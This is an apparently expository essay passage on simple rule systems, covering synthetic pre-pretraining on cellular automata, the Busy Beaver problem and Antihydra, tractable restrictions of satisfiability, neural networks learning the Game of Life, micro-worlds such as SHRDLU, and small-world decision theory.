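Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a network of 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Under the original settings, automata improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with the 8.6% Lee and colleagues reported for their best network of this size. They then changed only the spread of the input layer's random starting weights, reducing it from 1 to 0.02. This improved the network without automata by 9.0%, and the advantage of automata disappeared.

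In this experiment, a simple change to the settings helped more than the whole automaton phase. Stern and colleagues didn't search again for the best amount of automaton data under the new settings, so this test alone doesn't rule out some remaining benefit. They then tuned each method separately in networks of 336 million weights. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, automata still helped, as did a language of matching brackets. With a billion tokens, neither helped when the networks started from the best settings. This fits the idea that such training gives networks a head start, which matters less once they have enough text to learn the same thing.

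In those tests, the networks received a full course of text training in addition to the automaton phase. Stern and colleagues also tried replacing some of the text training with automaton training, and found that this never improved the prediction of text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on the same text again worked better than any of the artificial data they tried. In their largest test of this kind, they trained a network of 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, and replacing 1% of the text with automata or brackets gave no improvement.

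Lee and colleagues had also reported that 164 million tokens of automata prepared a network better than 1.6 billion tokens of text. Their method restarted the training algorithm between the preparatory text and the main text. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made a text-trained network worse, so the comparison may have understated how well text prepares a network, though they didn't re-examine it directly.

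Stern and colleagues then found that networks got worse at predicting automata, brackets and code once training on text began. Mixing the artificial data into every batch of text prevented this, but didn't reliably improve the prediction of text. Forgetting automata counts against the idea that training on them leaves a lasting foundation, though a network may still retain some useful methods it learned from them.

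### Larger networks and particular skills

A month earlier, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They tested networks of up to 7 billion weights on ten benchmarks of reading, science questions and common sense. At 3 billion weights, extra training on automata raised the average score by 1.2 points, from 49.4, and helped with three of four mixtures of training text. Training on brackets gave a similar gain, which persisted through 100 billion tokens of text. The same amount of extra training on ordinary text made almost no difference.

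Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores and make no claim about text prediction, so their results don't directly contradict the finding that automata stop improving text prediction once there is plenty of text. But they didn't vary the networks' starting settings, as Stern and colleagues point out, so a better starting point might remove these gains too. Most of their results also come from a single training run for each combination. Automata probably give language models a small benefit in some set-ups, but there is no good evidence yet that they are worth using when text is plentiful.

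In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on rule-based tasks and then on tests of specific skills. First training them to match brackets raised their accuracy at finding one value in a list of 30 labelled values from 10% to 98%. Learning to predict the next row of Rule 110 helped networks learn to add numbers written with their digits reversed, possibly because each symbol in both tasks depends on a few others nearby. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the training sequences.

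They also reported that, after a small amount of rule-based training, bigger networks reached the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. To test whether this training helps merely by giving the weights a better size, they shuffled the weights within each layer of their small networks. Shuffling kept the sizes the same but removed most of the gain. This shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but it doesn't show whether a network with better starting settings could have caught up without any rule-based training.

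Yamaguchi and colleagues think the useful skill is finding a specific earlier item. A closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one, and each cell in an automaton depends on the same part of the previous grid. Their networks got better at repeating lists from earlier in a text, but not consistently better at grammar, which earlier researchers had expected training on brackets to improve. If they are right, complexity isn't the main reason the training helps, because the rules for matching brackets are very simple and training on them helped about as much as training on automata.

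The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried a task in which a network removes repeated symbols from a list, which requires it to know whether a symbol has appeared but not where. This task lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points, but Jiang and colleagues had found that it helped smaller networks with both language and code.

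## Are smaller rule sets easier to deal with?

Whether smaller rule sets are easier to deal with depends on the task. Simple rules are easy to write down and to generate training data from, but someone might also want to list every rule set of a given size, run one of them, predict what it will do, prove something about it, recover it from data, or design something that works inside it. For the same rule set, one of these tasks can be easy and another hopeless.

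### Listing every rule set and running it

The number of possible rule sets grows very quickly with their size. There are only 256 elementary rules, so Wolfram could look at a picture of each. If each cell looks at two neighbours on each side instead of one, the table has 32 entries and there are about 4.3 billion possible rules. With three neighbours on each side, there are more than 10³⁸.

A complete list of programs can settle questions that are otherwise very hard. To prove that a task needs at least a certain amount of work, computer scientists have to rule out every faster method, including ones nobody has thought of. Wolfram avoids this problem for very small programs by running every program of a given kind and seeing which does the job fastest. One of his examples is a Turing machine that adds 1 to a binary number. The result is a lower limit only for machines of that size, because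 a machine with one more state might be faster.

Each step of a small rule set is easy to run, but the rule set may need many more steps to do the same job, as Rule 110 does when it simulates a Turing machine. The size of a rule table also doesn't determine how hard its behavior is to predict. Rules 30 and 150 have tables of the same size, but Rule 150 is much easier to predict.

### Shorter rules need less evidence

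The best argument for small rule sets is that they can be learned from fewer examples. The earlier figure of about 69 examples per bit, for an error rate below 1%, is one case of a general formula.

Suppose a learner considers at most 2ᴸ rules, each L bits long, and picks one that fits all m of its examples. The chance that any rule with an error rate of ε or more fits them all is less than 2ᴸ × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to accept, gives:

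ε = (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate is no higher than this limit. When L is large, the limit is about 0.69 × L/m, so it rises with the length of the rules, L, and falls with the number of examples, m.

In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. That makes 18 cases, so 18 bits specify any rule of this kind. By the formula, about 1,700 examples are enough for 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the learner instead considers every rule that depends on a 3 by 3 block of cells, there are 512 cases, and the same guarantee takes about 36,000 examples. The learner needs more examples to learn the same Game of Life rule because it has more alternatives to rule out.

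This is a real advantage of short rules, as long as the learner can find one that fits.

### The Busy Beaver problem

Proving things about small rule sets can be extremely hard. One example is the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting.

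| States | Possible tables | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | About 6 × 10¹⁶ | Unknown |

No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. We could run any n-state machine on a blank tape for S(n) steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it never halts. People can still try to find S(n) for a particular n by working out whether each machine of that size halts. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady solved it, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

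In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no five-state machine runs longer before halting came in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no academic affiliation, proved it.

The group first cut down the list. They started with an empty table and filled in an entry only when the machine reached it. Suppose the entry for state A reading 0 is "write 0, go right, stay in A". On a blank tape, this machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine entries. There are nearly 800 billion ways to fill those in, and the group could dismiss them all at once. They also treated two machines as the same if only the names of their states differed. This left 181,385,789 machines.

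They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of endless behaviour. Most rely on an idea that also works in chess. A bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because every bishop move from a white square ends on a white square. Similarly, a decider looks for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. If it finds one, the machine must run forever, and nobody has to follow it step by step to find out.

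No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so these needed individual proofs. One of them runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into an endless loop. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys combined the whole argument into one proof for Coq, a program that checks every logical step. Coq can check the proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

The winning machine's 47 million steps have a large shortcut. As the science journalist Brubaker explains in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Pascal Michel proved in 1993 that the machine in effect starts with x = 0 and repeatedly checks the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, it halts. So x goes from 0 to 6, 16, 34, 64 and onward, and after 14 replacements it reaches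 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The most notable machines with five or six states all have such a summary, although some researchers had expected the longest-running machines to have none.

### Antihydra and the six-state machines

A six-state machine has a table of only 12 entries, which fits in 56 bits. In June 2024 the group came across one, now called Antihydra, whose behaviour on a blank tape amounts to this:

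1. Start with x = 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If x is even, add 2 to the counter and replace x with 3x/2. If x is odd, subtract 1 from the counter and replace x with (3x − 1)/2.
3. Halt if the counter has reached −1. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The first values of x are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90. Six of these are even and one is odd, so they take the counter to 11. Nobody knows whether the counter will ever reach −1.

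The counter will almost certainly never reach −1. Odd and even values seem to turn up equally often, so the counter behaves as if a coin flip decided whether it goes up by 2 or down by 1. Let q be the chance that the counter ever ends up one lower than it is now. Half the time it goes down immediately. The other half, it goes up by 2 and then has to come down by one three times, which has probability q³. So q = ½ + ½q³, and the relevant solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Getting from 11 to −1 means coming down by one 12 times, which has a probability of 0.618¹², or about 0.3%.

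According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* page, researchers have followed the process for about 275 billion rounds, and the counter has passed 137 billion. If the coin-flip picture is right, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is now a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros before its first nonzero digit.

But the values of x are not coin flips, and nobody can prove that they will keep behaving like them. Brubaker compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture of 1937. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it's odd, you always reach 1 eventually. People have checked every starting number up to at least two billion trillion without finding an exception, but no amount of checking can prove it. Antihydra doesn't encode the Collatz conjecture, though people sometimes claim it does, and solving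 one wouldn't automatically solve the other. They seem to be hard for similar reasons.

Antihydra also shows that prediction and proof are separate problems. The value of x grows by about half in each round, and the number of Turing machine steps in a round grows with the square of x. The 275 billion rounds therefore correspond to a number of steps with nearly 97 billion digits. This shortcut is far better than any known for the centre column of Rule 30, but it hasn't settled whether the machine stops.

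Other six-state machines do halt, but after an extremely long time. The notation 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each one the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that halts after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), nobody could physically write out such numbers in standard notation. Running a small rule set is usually easy, but nobody could run this machine to the end without a shortcut.

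By 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained unsettled, counting equivalent machines once (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*), down from 964 on 8 September (BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR*, 2026). The 608 include Antihydra and some similar machines. AI has helped much more with the six-state machines than it did with the five-state ones. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they admit that this continues a tradition of predictions like Brady's, which was proved wrong after 34 years.

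### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Most mathematics can be derived from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, but if these axioms are consistent, they can't settle whether some Turing machines halt. One such machine goes through every possible proof from the axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine will never halt. But ZF can't prove this, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

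*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents such a machine with 7,910 states. Others had reduced this to 432 by August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four people reduced it to 335, 254, 230 and finally 215, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The table of the 215-state machine fits in about half a kilobyte.

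The true minimum is at least six, because the five-state proof settled every smaller machine. Aaronson wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether it might be as low as seven, eight or nine.

In one sense these results support the preference for small rule sets. Settling every machine of a given size can only get harder as the size grows, since adding an unused state to any machine makes it a larger one. But someone choosing a single rule set doesn't have to settle all the others. For example, if we add an instruction that makes Antihydra halt after a million rounds, the program is longer, but we can see at once that it halts.

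### When more rules make a problem easier

The same thing happens with satisfiability, one of the standard hard problems in computer science. We have a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and want values that meet all the conditions. Each condition lists alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The problem is NP-complete, and every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

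Now add a rule that no condition may have more than two alternatives. This version is called 2-SAT, and a program can solve it in time proportional to the length of the list. Take these three conditions:

- a or b
- not b, or c
- not b, or not c

Suppose b is true. Then the second line makes c true and the third makes c false, so b must be false, and the first line makes a true. After we guess one value, each later step is forced. With a condition like "a or b or c", making a false still leaves a choice between b and c, and choices like this can multiply until there are too many combinations to check.

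Another restriction allows a condition any number of alternatives, but at most one may say that a variable is true. Logicians call these Horn conditions, and an example is "if a and b are true, then c is true". A solver starts with every variable false and makes one true only when a condition forces it. Every change is unavoidable, so if some condition still fails at the end, there is no solution. With 1,000 variables, this takes at most 1,000 changes.

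A restriction makes the problem easier if it removes the difficult cases. A defender of small rule sets could fairly object that these restrictions also leave fewer problems to solve, which is a way of being smaller, but the number of rules doesn't explain the change in difficulty. A limit of three alternatives takes no longer to state than a limit of two, and with three the problem is still NP-complete.

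Go and chess are a similar comparison. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, remove any group of stones that has no empty point next to it, and may not recreate an earlier position. Whoever controls more of the board wins. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with its own moves, and special rules for castling, promotion, stalemate and capturing pawns in passing. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no program beat a Go player of that standard on equal terms until DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016.

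A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess programs could also get a rough idea of who was winning by adding up the values of the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value may depend on stones on the other side of the board. So the extra rules of chess, which make some pieces stronger than others, made it easier for programmers to write programs that could judge a position.

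The 19-year gap reflects effort as well as difficulty, since programmers had put far more work into chess. But Go itself shows how little the length of the rules matters. In 2002, a program worked out perfect play on a 5 by 5 board. Moving to the full 19 by 19 board adds almost nothing to the rules, but nobody expects the same method to solve the full game.

Designers also face a trade-off between using fewer kinds of parts and keeping designs small. Every logic circuit can be built from a single type of gate called NAND, which gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. But an XOR then takes four gates instead of one, and larger designs grow in much the same way. Still, the engineers of the Apollo guidance computer built its logic from one type of gate, which made the parts easier to test. Wolfram's hope that simple rules will make working designs more likely is therefore reasonable for manufacturing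 and checking. But the design work itself usually gets harder, as it does when building a computer in the Game of Life.

### Recovering a rule from its behaviour

The Game of Life should be easy to recover from data. A randomly filled board of 100 by 100 cells and the same board one step later almost certainly contain examples of all 18 combinations of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. Anyone who knows that the rule depends only on these two things can work out the rule from the two boards.

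Even if we could see only every third step, we could run each of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules of this kind for three steps and keep those that match. That takes about eight billion cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do in under a minute. Exhaustive search works well here because the list of possible rules is short and we know what is on it.

A neural network has to find the rule without that list, by adjusting its weights a little at a time. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, trained small networks to predict a board one or more steps ahead. They knew the minimum size of network that could do this, because they could set its weights by hand, but networks of that size rarely learned the rule from examples. Networks needed substantially more weights to learn it reliably, and near the minimum size, flipping the sign of a single starting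 weight could make training fail.

This short rule is awkward for a neural network because it depends on whether a total falls within a range. If each live neighbour counts as 2 and a live centre cell counts as 1, the cell will be live at the next step exactly when the total is 5, 6 or 7. The output of a typical unit in a neural network never falls as its input rises, so a single unit can't pick out that range. The network needs one unit that switches on at 5 and another that switches on at 8 and cancels the first, and training has to get both right.

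*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) also points to this narrow range. It makes the task much easier without shortening the rule, by giving the network units that suit it. These units apply polynomials, which can both rise and fall. For example, if T is the total, 2 − (T − 6)² is positive when T is 5, 6 or 7 and negative for every other whole number.

*Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) found that carefully chosen training boards helped networks learn the Game of Life, but that networks of the minimum size never learned to predict three or more steps ahead. It suggests that the game's unpredictability is probably to blame. That can't be the whole explanation, because trying all 262,144 rules would handle three steps easily, which means the data contain the necessary information and the training method fails to extract it.

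A network can also predict very well without finding the rule. Newton's law of gravity is a one-line formula in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. To test what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should have done this easily. Its predicted forces were badly wrong, and when the researchers fitted formulas to them, they got a different, physically meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems.

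Similarly, models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards were different. Grouping positions this way is enough to predict a legal move, which is all the models were trained to do.

More data doesn't seem to solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces did not appear inside the model even after training on 20 billion tokens. The paper then shows that the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits when it treated positions as continuous numbers instead of separate symbols and trained on slightly noisy data so that small errors didn't build up. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, decades before Newton explained why planets move that way.

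To get from Kepler to Newton, the network had to be allowed to see less. Given a long stretch of an orbit, it can fit an ellipse and read off the next point without working out any forces. If it sees only the last two positions, it can't do that. The next position is then approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

so the network has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With its view restricted to the recent past, the network did develop an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

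The restriction worked because where planets go next depends only on their present positions and velocities. The researchers knew this and built it in, which left the network far fewer ways to predict an orbit, much as the person recovering the Game of Life had only 18 cases to fill in.

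## What a fully knowable toy world leaves out

With both the orbits and the Game of Life, someone had already worked out which facts mattered. Toy worlds usually give a solver far more help than that. We can call a world fully knowable if it meets five conditions:

1. There is a complete list of its possible states, or a recipe for producing one.
2. The solver has all the rules for getting from one state to the next.
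3. The solver can see the current state.
4. The goal is precise enough that anyone can check whether a state meets it.
5. Nothing outside the description can affect what happens.

| | States listed | Rules known | Current state visible | Goal precise | Closed to outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle in the Game of Life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Except for the opponent's moves |
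| Poker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Except for the deal and other players' moves |
| Running a café | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

A café owner can't list everything that might happen to the business. They may foresee a burst pipe, but probably not a craze for a drink nobody has invented yet. Even the goal is unclear, since the owner may want profit, free weekends and contented staff without having decided how much of one to give up for another.

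### Complete rules, unknown results

A world can meet all five conditions and still be surprising, because specifying a world fully does not always mean knowing everything about it. In Life, a pattern called the R-pentomino has only five live cells but takes 1,103 steps to settle down, which people learned by running it. Life also has oscillators, which are patterns that return to their original form after a fixed number of steps. Conway's rule became public in 1970, but enthusiasts did not have oscillators for every possible number of steps until 2023, when they found the last two, for 19 and 41 steps. And because Life is universal, no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will die out.

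Even the people who write the rules can be surprised by the results. In December 2015, a player of *Dwarf Fortress*, a computer game about running a colony of dwarves, complained that cats kept dying. Von Csefalvay (2023) explains in *The hardest AI problem you've never heard of* that the cats were dying of alcohol poisoning because they walked through beer the dwarves had spilled and licked their paws, and the game tracked what each animal swallowed.

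Von Csefalvay contrasts *Dwarf Fortress* with chess, whose positions a program can in principle enumerate, but *Dwarf Fortress* also has a finite number of states because it runs on a computer with finite memory. A more important difference is that anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, while *Dwarf Fortress* players don't know all the rules of their game. Few players would have guessed, for example, that it kept track of cats' paws.

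### SHRDLU

Around 1970, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed studying intelligence in "micro-worlds", very simple settings such as a table of toy blocks. They accepted that most statements about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but hoped that a collection of them would eventually lead to programs that could handle more than toy settings.

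The most famous result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his doctorate. It controlled a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table and into a box, and a user could type orders and questions in ordinary English. In one conversation, Winograd told the program to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put "it" into the box. "It" could have meant either block, so the program printed its assumption that he meant the taller one, and the arm put that block in the box.

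SHRDLU turned phrases into searches. For example, "a red cube which supports a pyramid" became something like this:

```
find X and Y such that
  X is a block
  X is red
  X has equal sides
  Y is a pyramid
  X supports Y
```

The program looked for X and Y in a list of facts about the table. It turned orders into goals and broke those into smaller goals. To pick up a block with something on top, it first had to find a free space and move the upper object there. It also recorded its goals, so if a user asked why it had moved a block, it could give the larger goal that the move served.

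All of this relied on the list of facts being complete. SHRDLU could answer how many blocks were not in the box by counting those not listed as being in it. But someone who can't remember seeing scissors in a kitchen can't conclude that there are none.

### Dreyfus and the missing background

The best-known critic of this research was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), he argued that a micro-world leaves out the background knowledge people need to understand any part of everyday life. People can understand the worlds of business and the theatre, for example, only because they already understand a great deal else. A micro-world is therefore not a small piece of the everyday world, and joining many micro-worlds together won't produce the missing background.

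SHRDLU's treatment of ownership shows what he meant. Users could tell the program which blocks they owned, and it would then answer questions about those blocks correctly. But ownership was only a label on a list, and nothing in the program connected it with buying, lending or stealing. Adding those would have meant also adding money, promises and police.

Researchers met the same difficulty with children's stories. In one, two girls are shopping for Jack's birthday present. One wants to buy a kite, and the other warns her that Jack has a kite and will make her take "it" back. Readers know at once that "it" is the new kite. A program might use the rule that people don't want a second copy of something they already have. In a lecture, Dreyfus (1998) pointed out that this rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. The exceptions have exceptions too, such as a person with too many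 marbles. He also said that Minsky had once thought common sense would take about 100,000 facts, but a generation later considered AI the hardest problem science had ever tackled. Winograd was among those who gave up on AI, according to *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*.

Today's language models handle the kite story easily. They learned to handle such stories from enormous amounts of human writing, not from a collection of micro-worlds. Dreyfus was therefore right that micro-worlds were the wrong method, but computers could acquire the background he described.

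### The frame problem and Brooks's robots

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose a program uses logic to reason about actions. A statement that moving a block changes its position doesn't imply that the block keeps its colour, or that the other blocks stay where they are. The programmer has to state those facts separately. With 20 kinds of action and 500 facts that might change, this could take nearly 10,000 extra statements.

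One remedy is for the program to assume that nothing changes unless the description of an action mentions it. This works well on SHRDLU's table, where the programmer decided what each action does, but less well where actions have side effects that nobody wrote down. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that rescues its spare battery from a room by pulling out the wagon the battery is on, but fails to realise that this also brings out the bomb on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot to work out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn.

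Logicians have since found good ways to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged. Dennett's example raises the wider problem of how to tell which consequences are worth considering. In a micro-world, the designer has already solved this problem by leaving out everything irrelevant.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's main complaint in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) was that researchers did the hardest part themselves when they reduced a scene to a few symbols. A program given the facts that a person can sit or stand on a chair and that some bananas are out of reach only has to search for a plan. In a real room, it would first have to recognise the chair and notice that standing on it might help.

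Brooks also warned that programs developed in a simplified world can come to depend on its simplifications without anyone noticing. His robots, one of which collected empty drink cans from desks, worked in ordinary offices and constantly checked their surroundings instead of relying on a detailed internal model. Constant checking avoids much of the frame problem, because a robot that looks again doesn't need to work out what has stayed the same. But it doesn't help with things that are out of sight or haven't happened yet.

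### Why simplified cases often work

Sciences start with simplified cases. Galileo studied falling bodies by rolling balls down smooth ramps, an accepted simplification even though most hillsides are rough. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Sam Savage, who works on decisions under uncertainty, compares simple games of chance to paper aeroplanes. A model made of plastic blocks looks much more like an airliner, but a paper aeroplane flies, so it can teach us something about aerodynamics. He also compares arithmetic with accounting, where knowing that 1 + 1 = 2 is necessary but not sufficient.

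A simplification works if what it leaves out doesn't affect what it keeps. Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for summaries of cellular automata is an exact form of this condition. Galileo's ramp experiments meet it approximately, because friction slows the ball only a little and physicists can add it later as another force.

By this standard, SHRDLU's world was a reasonable model of stacking blocks but a poor model of owning them. Whether one block will fit on top of another depends on their shapes and hardly at all on who owns them, while questions about ownership depend almost entirely on what the program left out. Dreyfus's objection is therefore strong for language and social life, but much weaker for stacking blocks. Engineers can also make a real place more like a micro-world, for example by fencing off a factory robot and delivering every part to it in the same position.

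### Small worlds and large worlds

Decision theorists had faced a similar problem earlier. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the basis of modern Bayesian decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). In this theory, a person gives every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a value, then chooses the act with the highest average value. As evidence arrives, the person updates the probabilities using a fixed formula, Bayes' rule.

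Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose each egg in the omelet is worth 1, a ruined omelet is worth 0, and washing a saucer costs half an egg. If the chance that the egg is rotten is p, the average values are:

- bowl: 6 × (1 − p)
- saucer: 5.5 − p
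- throw away: 5

The bowl is best if p is below 10%, the saucer is best between 10% and 50%, and throwing the egg away is best above 50%.

Savage noticed that a cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. He dealt with this by splitting each state of the world in two, one where it does and one where it doesn't. This works for any doubt the cook thinks of, but not for possibilities the cook has never considered.

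Taken to its extreme, the theory would require people to choose one plan for their whole lives, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human could do it. In practice, people isolate a "small world" that ignores most distinctions. If only one egg in a dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of a small world, but it covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

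The outcomes in a small world are simplifications too. Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between a sedan and a convertible. Jones can treat owning the convertible as a definite outcome, although its value depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm and whether his family stays healthy. Savage could not give a complete rule for choosing a good small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience.

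The economist Ken Binmore thinks later Bayesians forgot this restriction. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he says that before the theory applies, a decision-maker must imagine every course that events might take, ask what she would believe after each one, and adjust these beliefs until they are consistent. After that, Bayes' rule is only a book-keeping device, because she has already decided how she would respond to any evidence. If something happens that she never considered, she needs a new list of possibilities, and Bayes' rule can't supply one. Binmore says nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

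According to Binmore, Savage called it ridiculous to use the theory outside small worlds. Savage was talking about planning a whole life in detail, but his reason, that nobody could do this, supports much of Binmore's reading. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, is more flexible and treats a Bayesian analysis as an argument that compares a real decision to a game of chance, a comparison that may or may not be convincing.

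Binmore and Savage seem to disagree about chess. Binmore says a game is a small world "almost by definition", but Savage thought playing chess by his own principle was "utterly beyond our power". Binmore's *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007) calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, which would make chess a large world. The disagreement comes from two different obstacles. The café owner can't list the possibilities, while chess players can describe them all but can't work out where they lead.

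Savage's theory ignores the second obstacle by assuming that an ideal person knows every logical consequence of what they know. Such a person could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand, and would know how many steps the R-pentomino takes to settle. A fully knowable toy world removes the café owner's problem but not the chess player's, of which computational irreducibility is an extreme case.

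### A world bigger than the agent

Size is a further obstacle. In March 2023, Khurram Javed, a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, gave a talk on what he called the big world hypothesis, and in 2024 he published a paper on it with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. According to the summary in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to behave, let alone find it.

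If they are right, an agent may have to keep learning even when the world's rules never change. Suppose a walker predicts the temperature using a notebook with room for only one number. The northern half of the country is always at 0°C and the southern half always at 20°C, and the walker spends weeks at a time in each. The best permanent guess is 10°C, which is always wrong by 10 degrees. A walker who updates the number to the latest reading is wrong only when crossing the border. A walker with a map and room for two numbers could record both temperatures and stop learning.

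Researchers usually test this idea by giving an agent a small memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the agent inside its world, such as the Game of Life. An agent made of N cells has at most 2ᴺ internal states, while the grid around it is infinite, so some behaviour is beyond its capacity however large it grows. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) adds that an agent inside its world would also have to model itself in every detail, which would take a model as big as the agent.

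An agent can still know the rules, since the 18 bits that specify Life would fit in almost any memory. But the state of a big world is too large for any agent inside it to know fully, even if the world's rule is very short.

Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only if its goal is what they call interactivity. An agent with this goal tries to behave in ways that are complex but predictable from its past experience. An agent with a simpler goal, such as staying where it is, might have nothing more to learn. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, so there was no outside world. The experiment tests whether a learning method can keep adapting, but not whether real problems are too big for the agents that face them.

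### A smiley face in the Game of Life

*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) describes a toy world that keeps much of this difficulty. The grid is 10³⁰ cells on each side. You choose the starting state of a square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on each side. The other cells start out random, and you can't see them before you choose. Flint asks whether any starting pattern for your square will turn the whole grid into something like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

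Your square covers one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, and most machines in Life break if a single stray cell touches them. One possible solution is to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, makes plans and spreads. Flint conjectured that anything able to control a region much larger than itself must work in a recognisably AI-like way.

Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern turned upside down, with nothing in between. The grid would then look the same upside down forever, so it could never become a smiley face. Flint therefore asked only for a pattern that works for at least 99% of random surroundings. At that standard, rival AIs are not a serious worry. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place, and the grid has about 10⁶⁰ places, so we can expect to find any given pattern of up to about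 199 cells. A pattern that size would fill roughly a 14 by 14 square, which is far too small for anything intelligent.

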